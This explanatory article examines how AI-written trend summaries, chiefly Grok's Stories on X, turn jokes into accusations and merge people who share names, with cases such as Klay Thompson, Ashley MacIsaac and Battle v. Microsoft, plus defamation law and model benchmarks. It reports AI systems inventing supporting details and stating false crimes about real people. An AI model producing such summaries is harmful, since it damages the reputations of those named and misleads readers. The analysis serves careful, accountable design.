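# How AI summaries of trending posts should handle claims about named people

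## How an AI summary of trending posts is made

A trend summary is a short AI-written text that describes what many social media posts on one topic are about. It looks like a small news article, with a headline and a paragraph, and appears above the posts. People read it to find out why a name or phrase is suddenly trending without going through thousands of posts. In 2024 the social network X published a trend summary that falsely reported that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses with bricks. The Columbia Journalism Review attributed the error to a joke.

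Source posts are the posts that the system reads when it writes the summary. They may come from witnesses, reporters, comedians, people with a grudge or accounts that a foreign government runs. Where they come from matters most when they concern an identifiable person, meaning a real person whom readers can recognise from the summary by name or by other details. For example, "the head teacher of the village school" identifies someone if the village has one school. A summary of such posts may contain a harmful allegation, which is a factual claim that would damage the person's reputation if readers believed it, such as a claim that the person committed a crime.

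### X's Stories

Platforms used to pay people to do this work. Twitter, which became X in 2023, had human moderators write up the news for a feature named Moments. The company closed it shortly after Elon Musk took over in late 2022, according to Bloomberg News' *Elon Musk’s X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024). Facebook had already dropped the hand-written descriptions from its own list of trends in 2016, explaining that it could hardly offer the list to everyone while people wrote the summaries. It instead showed only each topic and the number of users discussing it. A language model removes the need for people to write the summaries, but it does much less to reduce the work of checking them.

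X began testing AI summaries in early April 2024. Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company xAI, wrote them. According to Quartz, each summary had a headline and one paragraph, and the summaries replaced the old trending section for paying users. On 3 May, X launched the feature as "Stories" for Premium subscribers on the web and on iPhones. *Grok AI Starts Summarizing News for X Stories Feature* (2024) reproduced the announcement.

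Musk explained the plan in emails to the newsletter Big Technology, which published them in *Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*. Grok would base each summary on what users posted, "sometimes tens of thousands of X posts", without looking at the text of news articles. It would revise the summary as more information came in. Igor Babuschkin of xAI's technical staff described the aim as "making Grok understand the news purely from what is posted on X".

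The newsletter's author had written to Musk because Grok summarised a *Time* story without linking to it. The missing link annoys readers and hurts the publisher, but for a person in the news the bigger problem is that the summary isn't based on the article itself. A competent article about an accusation includes the denial, gives the status of any charges and is careful about who alleges what. Posts about the article often leave all of that out. Big Technology noted that working from posts alone might give X some distance from the copyright suits that publishers were then bringing against AI companies. If that was a motive, X tried to avoid copyright suits by excluding text that somebody had probably checked, which raised the risk of defamation suits. Using only posts may not even protect X from copyright suits. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos*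 asked what happens when users paste large parts of an article into their posts.

X's developer documentation is the best evidence of how the feature works in late 2026. *Search News* defines a news item as "An AI generated news story" and lists its parts, including a headline, a summary, a promotional "hook", the people and organisations concerned, a set of linked posts and a disclaimer. X also offers the stories to business customers through its *News lookup endpoint on the Enterprise API*, so the text can appear outside X. Everything PR News, a trade site for publicists, advises its readers in 2026 to assume that Grok will summarise any trend that involves them, but it is a weak source. X also has a help page that describes staff adding headlines to trends by hand, but the page is probably left over from Twitter, since it treats the 2020 US election as current. The documentation does not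 make clear whether Stories are still limited to paying users.

X is the best-documented case, but other platforms have tested similar features. In 2023, YouTube began testing AI that sorts comments into topics, and in 2024 Meta tried AI summaries of comments on Facebook and of trending topics on Threads.

### From posts to a sample

X explains how it detects trends and shows developers what a finished story looks like, but outsiders have to infer much of what happens in between.

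X's *Trends Recommendations* describes software that detects trends by counting phrases. The software splits posts into phrases, which "are often persons' names, locations, organizations", and discards swear words and posts from accounts with little credibility, such as new accounts with few followers. It then counts how often each remaining phrase occurs over various lengths of time and scores how "trendy" the phrase is. This yields millions of trends a day. For each user, X picks candidates by location and interests, and machine-learning models trained on users' clicks rank them "to optimize engagements".

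The procedure never checks whether a post is true. A name that ten thousand people repeat because of a false rumour can score as high as one they repeat because of a conviction. If users click more readily on scandal, the ranking will favour it. The credibility filter should stop the crudest fakes, from accounts opened that morning, but an established account that repeats the same story gets through. In October 2026, MPR News carried an Associated Press report, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), on videos that misused real names and photographs to spread disinformation about two Democratic candidates for the US Senate. A summary of such a trend could hurt both the candidates and the people whose identities the videos used.

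X reserves the right to keep some trends off its lists, including those that break the X Rules, are obscene, or invade the privacy of minors or victims of serious crimes. None of its stated grounds specifically covers adults whom users wrongly identify as the culprit.

Next, the software groups related posts, because people use different words for the same event. X gives the example of #MondayMotivation and #MotivationMonday, which its software can merge into one trend. Grok now does some sorting by subject too. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported Grok-powered timelines for more than 75 topics. Merging is riskier when the posts are about people. Posts about two people with the same name can end up in one group. A group about an event can also combine posts about the suspect, the victim and the witness with jokes about them, and the text generator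 then has to determine who did what.

The system must also choose which posts in the group to read and which to show. Musk said some stories involve tens of thousands of posts. X's sample story for developers, from November 2025, links to ten. X does not explain how it chose those ten, or whether the summary is mainly based on them. If a summary draws on 20,000 posts, a reader who opens all ten links has seen one post in 2,000, and the post that started an accusation may not be among them.

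Sampling is especially likely to leave out denials. In an invented example, 9,000 posts repeat a false claim that a shopkeeper stole from a charity, and 30 posts link to a police statement clearing the shopkeeper. A system that reads 50 of these posts at random will miss all 30 about 85% of the time. Reading every post helps only somewhat, because only one post in 301 links to the statement and the model still has to give it weight. Choosing posts by popularity, which the Columbia Journalism Review described as the basis of Grok's summaries, probably makes the problem worse, because an accused private person tends to have fewer followers than the accounts spreading the accusation.

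### From a sample to a published text

The language model then writes the headline, the summary and the hook. Social Media Today noted in an early review that the posts have to be accurate and the system has to interpret them accurately. Either can fail without the other. Among the examples that the Columbia Journalism Review collected, Grok's summaries falsely reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had been ejected from government and that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with missiles. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Get All Its News From X* found that the summaries often presented jokes as real news. A model can also invent a detail that appears in none of the source posts, such as a date, a street or the word "arrested". Such details make an accusation more believable, and the person accused has no post to point to and rebut.

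A less obvious failure is a change in attribution, the wording that identifies who made a claim, such as "the police said". The sample story from X, about a fall in the shares of the computing company Nebius, contains a mild example. In the summary, "X users see the dip as a buying opportunity", but in the hook, written to promote the same story, "analysts and investors" are calling it a golden buying chance. The change does little harm here, since the summary also reports that analysts rated the shares a buy, but the hook credits anonymous users' opinion to people with professional standing. If the posts had been about a theft, a similar change from "users claim" to "police say" would have turned gossip into an official accusation.

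The sample also shows that the format reports revenue, losses, share prices and users' mood in the same confident tone. That is tolerable for a company's quarterly results, which anyone can look up. But when a summary describes a stranger's conduct in that tone, readers can't tell whether the claim is based on a court document or a dozen angry posts.

X then displays the text. On the Explore page, as redesigned in April 2024, the headline was at the top and the summary came above users' posts, much as in a news article, according to a Mashable report in the AI Incident Database. A disclaimer says that the story summarises users' posts and "may evolve over time", and adds, "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs." Geek News Central (2024) recorded those words at the launch, and they were still in place in the sample of November 2025. Their legal effect is for the courts to decide, but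 they give readers little information because they apply equally to every sentence of every story. A reader cannot learn from them that the revenue figure is solid and the accusation is not. The disclaimer is also a separate field in the data that developers receive, and X's definition of a story makes only the identification number mandatory. Nothing in the format requires another company's website to display the disclaimer next to the headline.

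Updates are supposed to correct early mistakes. Musk promised Big Technology that "As more information becomes available, the news summary will update", and the Nebius story, about events of 11 to 14 November, shows an update time of 17 November. That delay is fine for a slow business story, but the first hours matter most for an accusation, and people who read the first version may never see the second. Developers can search for stories up to 30 days old. The data format has a field for the time of the last update but none for earlier versions or a correction notice, so a returning reader cannot see that a name has been removed. Copies elsewhere may not change. If people lose interest before anyone posts the truth, a system that relies only on posts has no new information with which to correct the summary.

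### Summaries and chatbot answers

Grok also answers users' questions, and this chatbot is easy to confuse with the trending summaries because both carry the Grok name. The chatbot responds to a user's question, and its answer goes first to that user. X says that Grok can decide for each question whether to search public posts and the web, and warns that it may "missummarize" or miss context. Users now routinely ask it about posts, and Indicator, a publication on digital deception, keeps a public dashboard of the posts that draw the most requests for a Grok fact-check. In October 2026, X extended this question answering to marketers with bots that search posts and brand mentions in reply to conversational queries (Hutchinson, 2026, *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*).

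X's software produces trend summaries without a user asking a question. It picks the subject, writes one text and shows it to everyone whose interests or location match. Readers may never have heard of the person in the headline, and so have no particular reason to doubt what it says.

During the 2026 campaign, posts on X spread false allegations that Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, had sexually assaulted former staff members. *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (Unger, 2026) reports that Grok, when asked, correctly called the allegations a Russian fabrication. Grok also estimated that four accounts spreading them had over 3 million views, compared with about 5,000 for two posts debunking them. Unger writes as an open partisan, the view counts come from Grok itself, and no trend summary was involved. Still, Grok gave the correct answer to someone who already suspected the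 allegations were false. A summarizer would have to check them without being asked before publishing anything about the trend.

### When an error is defamation

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant, that it reached at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that it did harm. Carelessness is often enough to show fault if the claimant is a private individual, but public figures must show more. Courts presume harm for some grave accusations. Other countries divide the burden differently. In England, for example, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, and the claimant has to show serious harm to reputation. A trend summary is meant to reach other people, and it can state something as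 fact even when the source post did not, as when software rewrites as news a joke that no sensible reader would take as an accusation.

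## Telling a joke or figure of speech from an accusation

The false story about Klay Thompson is the best-known case of a trend summary turning a joke into an accusation. Enough of the material survives to trace the story almost line by line.

### From missed shots to a police investigation

On 16 April 2024 the Golden State Warriors lost 118–94 to the Sacramento Kings, which ended their chances of reaching the basketball play-offs. Klay Thompson, once one of the sport's great shooters, scored no points. He missed all ten of his shots, including six from three-point range, according to BroBible's *Twitter's Latest Broken Feature, An AI-Powered Trending Tab, Accuses Klay Thompson*. Fans call a shot that hits the rim and bounces away a "brick".

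That night, many X users posted the same joke, which Downer (2024) reproduced in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal*. The supposed victim begins "I am ok", then says that bricks have vandalised the house and a window is gone. Once their hands stop shaking, the victim calls the sheriff. When the police ask who did it, the victim names Klay Thompson.

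Grok reported this as news, falsely describing Thompson as "accused of vandalizing multiple houses with bricks in Sacramento". Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference* (2024) reproduces the full summary and reports that it ranked fifth on the trending list.

Slang only partly explains Grok's mistake, though Engadget and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) both blamed it. The joke post contains no slang that a reader must decode, because it describes actual bricks breaking a window. A model that knew every word of basketball slang could still have believed it. Believing the post also doesn't explain everything that Grok added.

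| False statement in Grok's text | Nearest match in the joke post |
|---|---|
| Thompson faces accusations of vandalism | The "victim" names Thompson to the police |
| Several people reported damage to their houses | One house, but many users posted the text as their own |
| Bricks shattered windows | A window "was gone" |
| Authorities are investigating | The "victim" calls the sheriff, and the police ask one question |
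| The community is shaken | The "victim" has shaking hands |
| Nobody reported injuries | "I am ok" |
| It happened in Sacramento | None, but the game took place there |
| Thompson has not yet issued a statement | None |
| The motive is unclear | None |

The Decoder counted the broken windows, the investigation, the shock and the lack of injuries as details that Grok made up, but Grok seems to have taken several of them from the joke post and rewritten them in the language of a crime report. Some of the matches in the table are guesses, since other source posts may have supplied the same details, but the matches for the window and the police are clear.

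Three separate errors contributed to the result, and correcting one would not have corrected the others.

Reading slang literally is a vocabulary error. Some fans wrote that Thompson was "shooting bricks", which a system might take to mean building materials. Knowing more slang, or noticing that everyone was discussing a basketball game, would fix this.

Taking a joke as a report means misunderstanding what the writer is doing. The words in the joke post have their usual meanings, but the people posting it don't expect anyone to believe it. To recognize the joke, a system has to connect the post to Thompson's ten misses and detect that dozens of supposed victims tell the same story in the same words.

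Inventing support means adding made-up facts that make a claim more credible. It would be an error even if the accusation were sincere. If a resident really had accused Thompson of breaking a window, "Authorities are investigating" would still be false unless the authorities were investigating. The line about Thompson's silence is especially misleading because in a newspaper it usually implies that a reporter asked for a comment, and Grok had not asked anyone.

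Thompson's fame gave him some protection, because millions of people knew about the game and the story was funny to anyone who did. An amateur who had a bad night for a village team would have had none, because most readers of the summary would not have known about the match.

Fans continued the joke after the story was published. Engadget found them posting mock confirmations under the story, where X also displayed its usual advice to verify Grok's output. Such posts are a problem for a system that revises its summaries as new posts arrive, because a sarcastic "can confirm, he got my house too" can look like another witness's account. Downer reported the next day that the false story was still up, although viral posts had pointed out the mistake.

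### Other jokes that became headlines

Eight days earlier, during the solar eclipse of 8 April, users had joked that something was wrong with the sun. A comedian wrote the top post. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok Creates Bizarre Fake News About the Solar Eclipse* reported that Grok's headline was "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled" and that its text falsely claimed scientific authorities had offered no explanation. As in the Thompson story, Grok found no official statement among the jokes and reported the lack of one as a development.

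Another joke did concern an identifiable person, the mayor of New York. After an earthquake, users wrote that the mayor would send thousands of police officers into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it struck again. The Decoder reported that Grok also treated this false claim as true.

A system could reject the earthquake story on its content alone, because nobody can shoot an earthquake. Rejecting the eclipse jokes requires a little astronomy or a calendar. The brick story is harder to reject, since people do throw bricks through windows and a famous athlete could too. A plausibility check is little help with the jokes most likely to hurt someone, because those would be believable if the writer meant them literally.

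### What current models can do

The version of Grok that made these mistakes is now outdated. Models have become much better at the separate skills involved, but the results depend heavily on which model a company uses and how much context it is given.

Slang is perhaps the clearest case. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, and asked four models to define the terms. Some terms, such as "bear", "tea" and "drag", also have everyday meanings, so they pose much the same problem as "brick". For two of the models, the researchers checked 50 answers by hand under each of two prompts. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined it correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 26%. When the prompt included an example sentence and identified the term as queer slang,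 all 50 definitions were correct. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64% correct to 90%, with the remaining 10% partly right.

A summariser, however, gets no hint that today's trending word is slang. Automatic scores in the same study rose when the models received either the hint or the sentence, so context alone does help, but the perfect result came with both. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of slang on Reddit, identifies slang that reuses existing words as particularly difficult, because a model has to infer the meaning from what may be a long conversation.

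Models vary greatly in how well they recognise sarcasm. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) includes a set of deliberately difficult sarcastic posts and measures recall, the share of them that a model recognises as sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them and GPT-5 Mini 99%, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, recognised about 26% and GPT-5 Nano only 4.6%. Price is a poor guide to this ability. Processing 50,000 posts cost $0.98 with GPT-5 Nano and $1.18 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which also recognised every sarcastic post.

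Models did worse on other tests. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified 70% to 77% of items in three established sarcasm datasets. Pictures add another difficulty, because a caption may be sarcastic only when read with its image. *CFMS* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Chinese and English items that combine text and images. They were 72% to 79% accurate in identifying sarcasm, but only 42% to 65% accurate in identifying metaphor. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these figures don't show the limits of current models.

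Two studies of satire from October 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models whole articles from two satirical websites, The Onion in the United States and The Betoota Advocate in Australia. The models had to identify the real person, event or habit each article mocked and explain the joke. Another AI model marked the answers from 1 to 5. Two versions of GPT-5.6, tested on 100 Australian articles, scored 4.1 to 4.5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for the explanation. Four small open models scored around 2 for the target and often made the Thompson error, restating the article's invented people and events as fact.

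In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a single sentence was satirical or factual. They took sentences from Romanian news and satire sites, replaced all names with general labels, and replaced some Romanian words with words from other languages. On the version checked by human annotators, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The measure weights satirical and factual sentences equally, so random guessing would score about 50%. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.6% after extra training on the task. The checked set is small, with 391 variants of 50 original sentences, and the mixing of languages makes it unusually hard. Even on the original Romanian, the best model without that extra training scored only 71.3%.

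Context probably explains much of the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave each model a complete article and told it that the article was satirical. Smădu and colleagues gave each model one sentence without names, and the model had to work out the rest. A source post falls between the two. It is short, but it comes with an account name, replies and other posts about the same event, and discarding these makes the summariser's task harder.

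AI systems also mistake factual claims for jokes. In the Romanian tests, GPT-5 mini took more than a quarter of the factual sentences for satire, and after the shooting of the political activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, Grok dismissed authentic footage as a joke. Simply making a system more suspicious of odd claims would prevent some false accusations, but it would also lead the system to wrongly reassure readers that some real events hadn't happened.

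### Many posts instead of one sentence

Almost all of these tests use single sentences, posts or articles. The closest to a trend summary is *SoMe* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that work with social media, which includes a task of summarising trending topics from large numbers of posts. The researchers started with 200 topics from late 2024 and had GPT-4o write reference summaries with the help of web searches. Reviewers pointed out inaccuracies and refined the prompt to improve the summaries, and 154 were included in the benchmark. But every query asks for the event's "time, place, and plot", which assumes that there was an event. A system asked this about the brick joke would have to reject the question to answer correctly, and the benchmark is not designed to measure whether it would.

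*OPOR-Bench* (2025), which tests reports on public opinion, has a similar limitation. Its systems receive both news and tweets, but the prompt for the event summary relies on the news and requires the type of crisis, cause, impact and time. Those categories are reasonable for a flood, but when the event is a joke, a model required to describe its impact may invent one, such as distress in the community.

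*Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) tested how sarcasm affects models that answer factual questions from ten retrieved passages. When the researchers rewrote all the passages sarcastically but kept the facts correct, accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. When they placed sarcastic passages with false facts beside correct ones, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.9 points across four models. The false facts may have caused this drop regardless of tone, since the experiment did not include matching false passages in a neutral style. The models are also long out of date, and answering a question is easier than deciding whether a topic contains any news.

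Human baselines are scarce too. The "human" score in Denitto and Savoldi compares a reference definition with shorter versions of itself, so it does not measure how well people understand slang. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same sentences and questions to 211 students and six models to study how closely their interpretations align. A platform would want to know how often an ordinary editor reading the same thousand posts would mistake a joke for news, and neither paper measures this.

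A leading model of late 2026 would probably recognise the brick joke if it saw the post together with the score of the game. But the evidence for this is indirect, and it is little help in predicting how a small model would read a sample of posts without the score.

### How courts read words that nobody means literally

Courts had to separate jokes and figures of speech from accusations long before AI summarisers existed. Their answers are useful to a summariser because they concern what readers understand, which also determines whether a summary harms someone.

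The leading American case on exaggeration is *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. A property developer wanted a Maryland city to let him build more housing on some of his land, and the city wanted to buy another piece for a school. At public meetings, residents called his negotiating position "blackmail". The local newspaper reported this, and the developer sued. A jury awarded him $17,500, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Blackmail is a crime, but the newspaper had described the negotiations accurately and in full, so the Court held that "even the most careless reader" would have recognised the word as "rhetorical hyperbole" from people who thought the developer was being unreasonable.

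*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) limits that protection. After a fight at a school wrestling match in Ohio, a newspaper columnist accused the coach of lying under oath about it. The Supreme Court ruled that calling the column opinion did not protect the newspaper, because "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". It did not decide whether the accusation was true. The test is whether a reasonable reader could take the words to state or imply a fact about the person, and whether evidence could prove that fact false. An accusation of perjury can meet this test because a court can investigate it, but no court can establish whether somebody is a disgrace to wrestling.

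A trend summary that says "users believe the coach lied under oath" still conveys a harmful allegation, even though it attributes the belief to users. But "users think the coach is a disgrace" is an opinion, at least if nothing around it hints at an unstated offence.

English courts, by contrast, generally settle on a single meaning that an ordinary reasonable reader would give the words. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), a woman had written on Facebook that her former husband "tried to strangle me". The trial judge consulted a dictionary, which defined "strangle" as either to kill by squeezing the throat or to squeeze the throat painfully. He reasoned that "tried to" had to refer to killing, since the man had succeeded in squeezing her neck. He also found that the man had not intended to kill her, so she lost at trial.

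The UK Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. Ordinary readers scroll through Facebook quickly, and their reaction to a post is "impressionistic and fleeting"; they do not analyse it with a dictionary. Such a reader would have understood the post to mean that the man had grasped the woman by the throat, which was true, so she won. The trial judge had reasoned logically and attended to every word, but he found an accusation of attempted murder that the woman had not made. A language model asked for the precise literal meaning of a post could easily make the same mistake.

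### When a paraphrase becomes a new accusation

A summariser can make this kind of mistake without misreading anything. Suppose it had reduced the Greenbelt articles to "Residents accuse developer of blackmail". The residents did use that word, but the summary would have left out the account of the negotiations, from which readers could tell that the word wasn't meant literally. Shortening a text tends to remove this sort of background because the accusation is more striking than the zoning dispute.

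Replacing the word is risky too. "Woman says former husband tried to murder her" would have misstated what the woman in *Stocker* wrote. The Thompson summary went further by adding witnesses and an investigation to a literal reading. Each summary contains an accusation that no poster seriously made, which a court may treat as a new statement by the platform.

A phrase that was harmless in a fan's post can also become defamatory when a summariser repeats it. The UK Supreme Court took into account that people read Facebook posts as casual conversation. A trend summary has a headline and the even tone of a news report, so readers have reason to take its words more literally.

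Asking a model to translate figurative language into plain language first is unreliable. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that how well models drew conclusions from metaphorical sentences depended more on features such as sentence length and shared words than on the metaphors. Some of the models' supposedly literal paraphrases still contained metaphors, and the study concluded that people need to check them thoroughly. Newer models may do better, but the safest summary often doesn't paraphrase the joke. For example, "Fans are joking about Klay Thompson's ten missed shots" explains why his name is trending without mentioning a crime.

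### A procedure for ambiguous posts

The system should list the possible readings of the source posts, including the harmless ones, before it writes anything about an identifiable person. In an invented example, forty posts say that the landlord of a village's only pub "poisoned the whole quiz team". The writers may mean that the food was awful, which is an opinion. They may mean that people fell ill after eating it, which is an allegation about food safety, or that the landlord deliberately put something in it, which is an allegation of a serious crime. A system that considers only "joke" and "crime" will miss the food safety allegation.

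It should then look for context that shows which reading is more likely. A photograph of a burnt pie and a string of laughing replies would support the first, while posts from team members describing symptoms and a hospital visit would support the second. For Thompson, the context was the score, the timing and the identical wording of the posts. Repetition of the word "poisoned" isn't evidence for either reading, since people repeat a good joke as readily as a serious warning.

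Separate questions seem to work better here than one broad question. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested whether models could recognise German tweets that fall under the criminal law on insult and defamation. The questions in the underlying scheme are, in order, whether a post targets a living person or a specific group, whether it is disparaging, and whether it makes a factual claim or a value judgment. Further questions weigh value judgments against freedom of expression. If the post makes a factual claim, the scheme stops, because the text alone cannot establish whether the claim is true.

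GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 out of 1, on a measure that weights criminal and lawful posts equally, when it was given little more than the titles of the relevant laws. It scored 0.716 when it was asked the questions one at a time and given similar examples. The examples probably account for some of the gain. Asking separate questions also gave the best average result in the main experiments with four open models, though not the best result for every model. Even in their best setups, these models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts, and most of the posts they flagged were lawful. Gnadt and colleagues therefore recommend using such systems to sort posts for human review, not to make decisions alone.

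The last step is to withhold the claim if the harmful reading rests on wording alone. If the system has only forty posts containing "poisoned" and nothing else, it should leave the landlord out. Adding "allegedly" would not help, because the uncertainty is about whether anybody has made an allegation. If context supports the harmful reading, the system has established only what the posters mean. It still needs to check whether they are right and whether they are talking about the same landlord.

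A joke can also be unsafe to repeat. If money disappears from a shop and users joke about a named cashier's new car, they are implying that the cashier stole it. The reasoning in *Milkovich* applies to that implied claim, however funny the post is. A summary should describe a joke about a person only when its harmless meaning is clear without the accusation, as it is with ten missed shots.

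## Establishing which person a post is about

Once a system finds a sincere accusation in the posts, it has to work out who is being accused. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why this is hard. Several people can share a name, as Barack and Michelle Obama do, and one person can go by several names, such as "Barack Obama" and "President Obama". *LEAD* (2025), which deals with research paper authors, adds abbreviations, translation errors and pseudonyms. Posts on X also contain nicknames, misspellings and account handles.

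A system can merge two people into one or split one person into two. Splitting can do harm, for example if an accused woman posts a denial under a nickname and the system doesn't connect it with her. Merging is usually worse, because it can attribute someone else's criminal record to an innocent person.

### From a name to a person

Software that links names to people typically marks the words that look like names, finds records of people with those names, and picks the record that most closely matches the text around each name. *ADAM* (2025), a project on biographical questions, describes one way to compare texts, which is to turn the question and each biography into lists of numbers, treat the lists as directions in space, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the texts.

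Each step can go wrong. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests the first step with about 12,000 human names that a model could mistake for something else, such as a medical syndrome. If the software mistakes a surname for an illness, it won't run the checks it uses for people.

The later steps fail when the right person has no record. Most people aren't in any encyclopedia, so the only record under a shopkeeper's name may belong to a footballer or a murderer. The closest match is then the wrong person, so the software needs the option of selecting no match.

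A language model may also skip these steps. Given several passages that contain the same name, it can combine them into one paragraph, using "he" throughout, without checking whether they are about the same person.

### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia. In December 2025 he learned that a Google AI Overview, an AI-written summary that often appears above search results, had falsely described him as a sex offender. His court claim, as CKOM reported, alleges that the overview falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm. The overview also falsely listed him as being on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac's only real legal trouble was a 2001 discharge for possessing marijuana, according to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*.

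Google's AI summary mixed up the biographies of the musician Ashley MacIsaac and another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, The Globe and Mail reported in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The false information about MacIsaac came from articles about the other man. After the mistake became public, a search for the musician's name alone no longer produced an AI biography. But a search for his name plus a town connected with the other man still returned the false statement that MacIsaac had been "convicted of sexual assault".

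Google hasn't explained in detail what went wrong, but that second search suggests a cause. The name probably retrieved pages about the musician, the town retrieved pages about the other man, and the model wrote as if they were all about one person. Extra details normally help to separate people with similar names, but in this case the town matched the wrong man.

The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled MacIsaac's 19 December concert after seeing the false claims. It later apologised and attributed the decision to "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". MacIsaac said he was afraid when he next went on stage. He also worried about trouble at the US border and about venues that might have turned him down without telling him why, a kind of loss that is very hard to prove.

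In February 2026 the musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He argued that the company was liable for the AI summary's defective design and for the foreseeable repetition of its false claims (National Post, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*). He ended the suit on 29 July. The notice gave no reason, and no court had tested his claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

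Google's corrections had the side effect of keeping MacIsaac's name beside the other man's crimes. In May, the National Post found that AI Overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the removed errors, while a search for the other man's offences returned an accurate warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

### Battle v. Microsoft

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches aerospace and is known as "The Aerospace Professor". Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

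According to the educator's complaint, a search for his name on Microsoft's Bing produced a short text that described the two men as one person. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024) quotes the text. After introducing The Aerospace Professor, the text continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", which was false about the educator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reproduces more of the text, which gave the offences as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

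Quinn Emanuel uses the case to show how AI can combine accurate facts into a false statement. The professor and the prison sentence are both real, so a program that checks each half of the statement separately will find a good source for each. No source supports the false connection between them. The second half uses only the surname, which both men share, and "However" makes the statement read like a surprising turn in one man's life.

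The law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* that someone reading ordinary search results might have noticed two stories and two spellings. Readers of the merged text don't get that chance. Spelling is also an unreliable clue, since Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner prints the quoted text with "Jeffery" and Quinn Emanuel prints it with "Jeffrey".

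Battle sued in July 2023 without a lawyer, alleging professional and personal harm to himself and his family. His seven claims included defamation, negligence and product liability, and he asked for damages and permanent removal of the false information. Microsoft responded that he had agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. He had opened a Microsoft account in 2003, and the company's terms required arbitration of almost any dispute about its services.

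In October 2024 the US District Court for the District of Maryland, in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), accepted this argument, sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the lawsuit. It did not decide whether Bing had defamed Battle. Under the terms, the arbitrator can order a remedy only for Battle, so even if he wins, Microsoft would not have to change how Bing treats other people's names. The defence also depended on Battle having an account. A platform may have no such agreement with someone in a trend summary who has never used it.

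An AI summary can confuse two people even when their names are not similar. James Keene's story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which he goes into a prison to seek a confession from another inmate. In a complaint amended in October 2026, Keene alleges that AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). He has not proved the allegations in court. If they are true, the software may have confused him with the other inmate, who appears in the same articles. Companies are at risk too. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams.

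### How often models confuse people

The recent experiments below tested models on related tasks, but none involved summarising posts about two people with the same name.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport researchers. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, judged whether pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person, based on the names, some paper titles, the main journals or conferences, and the surnames of shared co-authors. Both rated seven pairs as matches with at least 80% confidence, and a manual review confirmed six.

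The seventh pair were two people with the same Korean surname but different given names. Both models gave more weight to their shared collaborators than to the difference in names. Seven pairs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but this mistake shows that a second model adds little protection if the same evidence leads both to the same error. Sonnet alone matched another 117 pairs, and the researchers held these back until they had stronger evidence.

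*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) tested whether a model could name the speakers in transcripts of public meetings. Of the surnames the model produced, 78% matched those found by human assistants, and it found 84% of the surnames the assistants had recorded. Some of the extra names may be correct names the assistants missed. But in 86% of one group of disagreements, the name the model gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript, which suggests that it had attributed one real person's words to another. A simple check for invented names would not catch this error, because the name is in the source.

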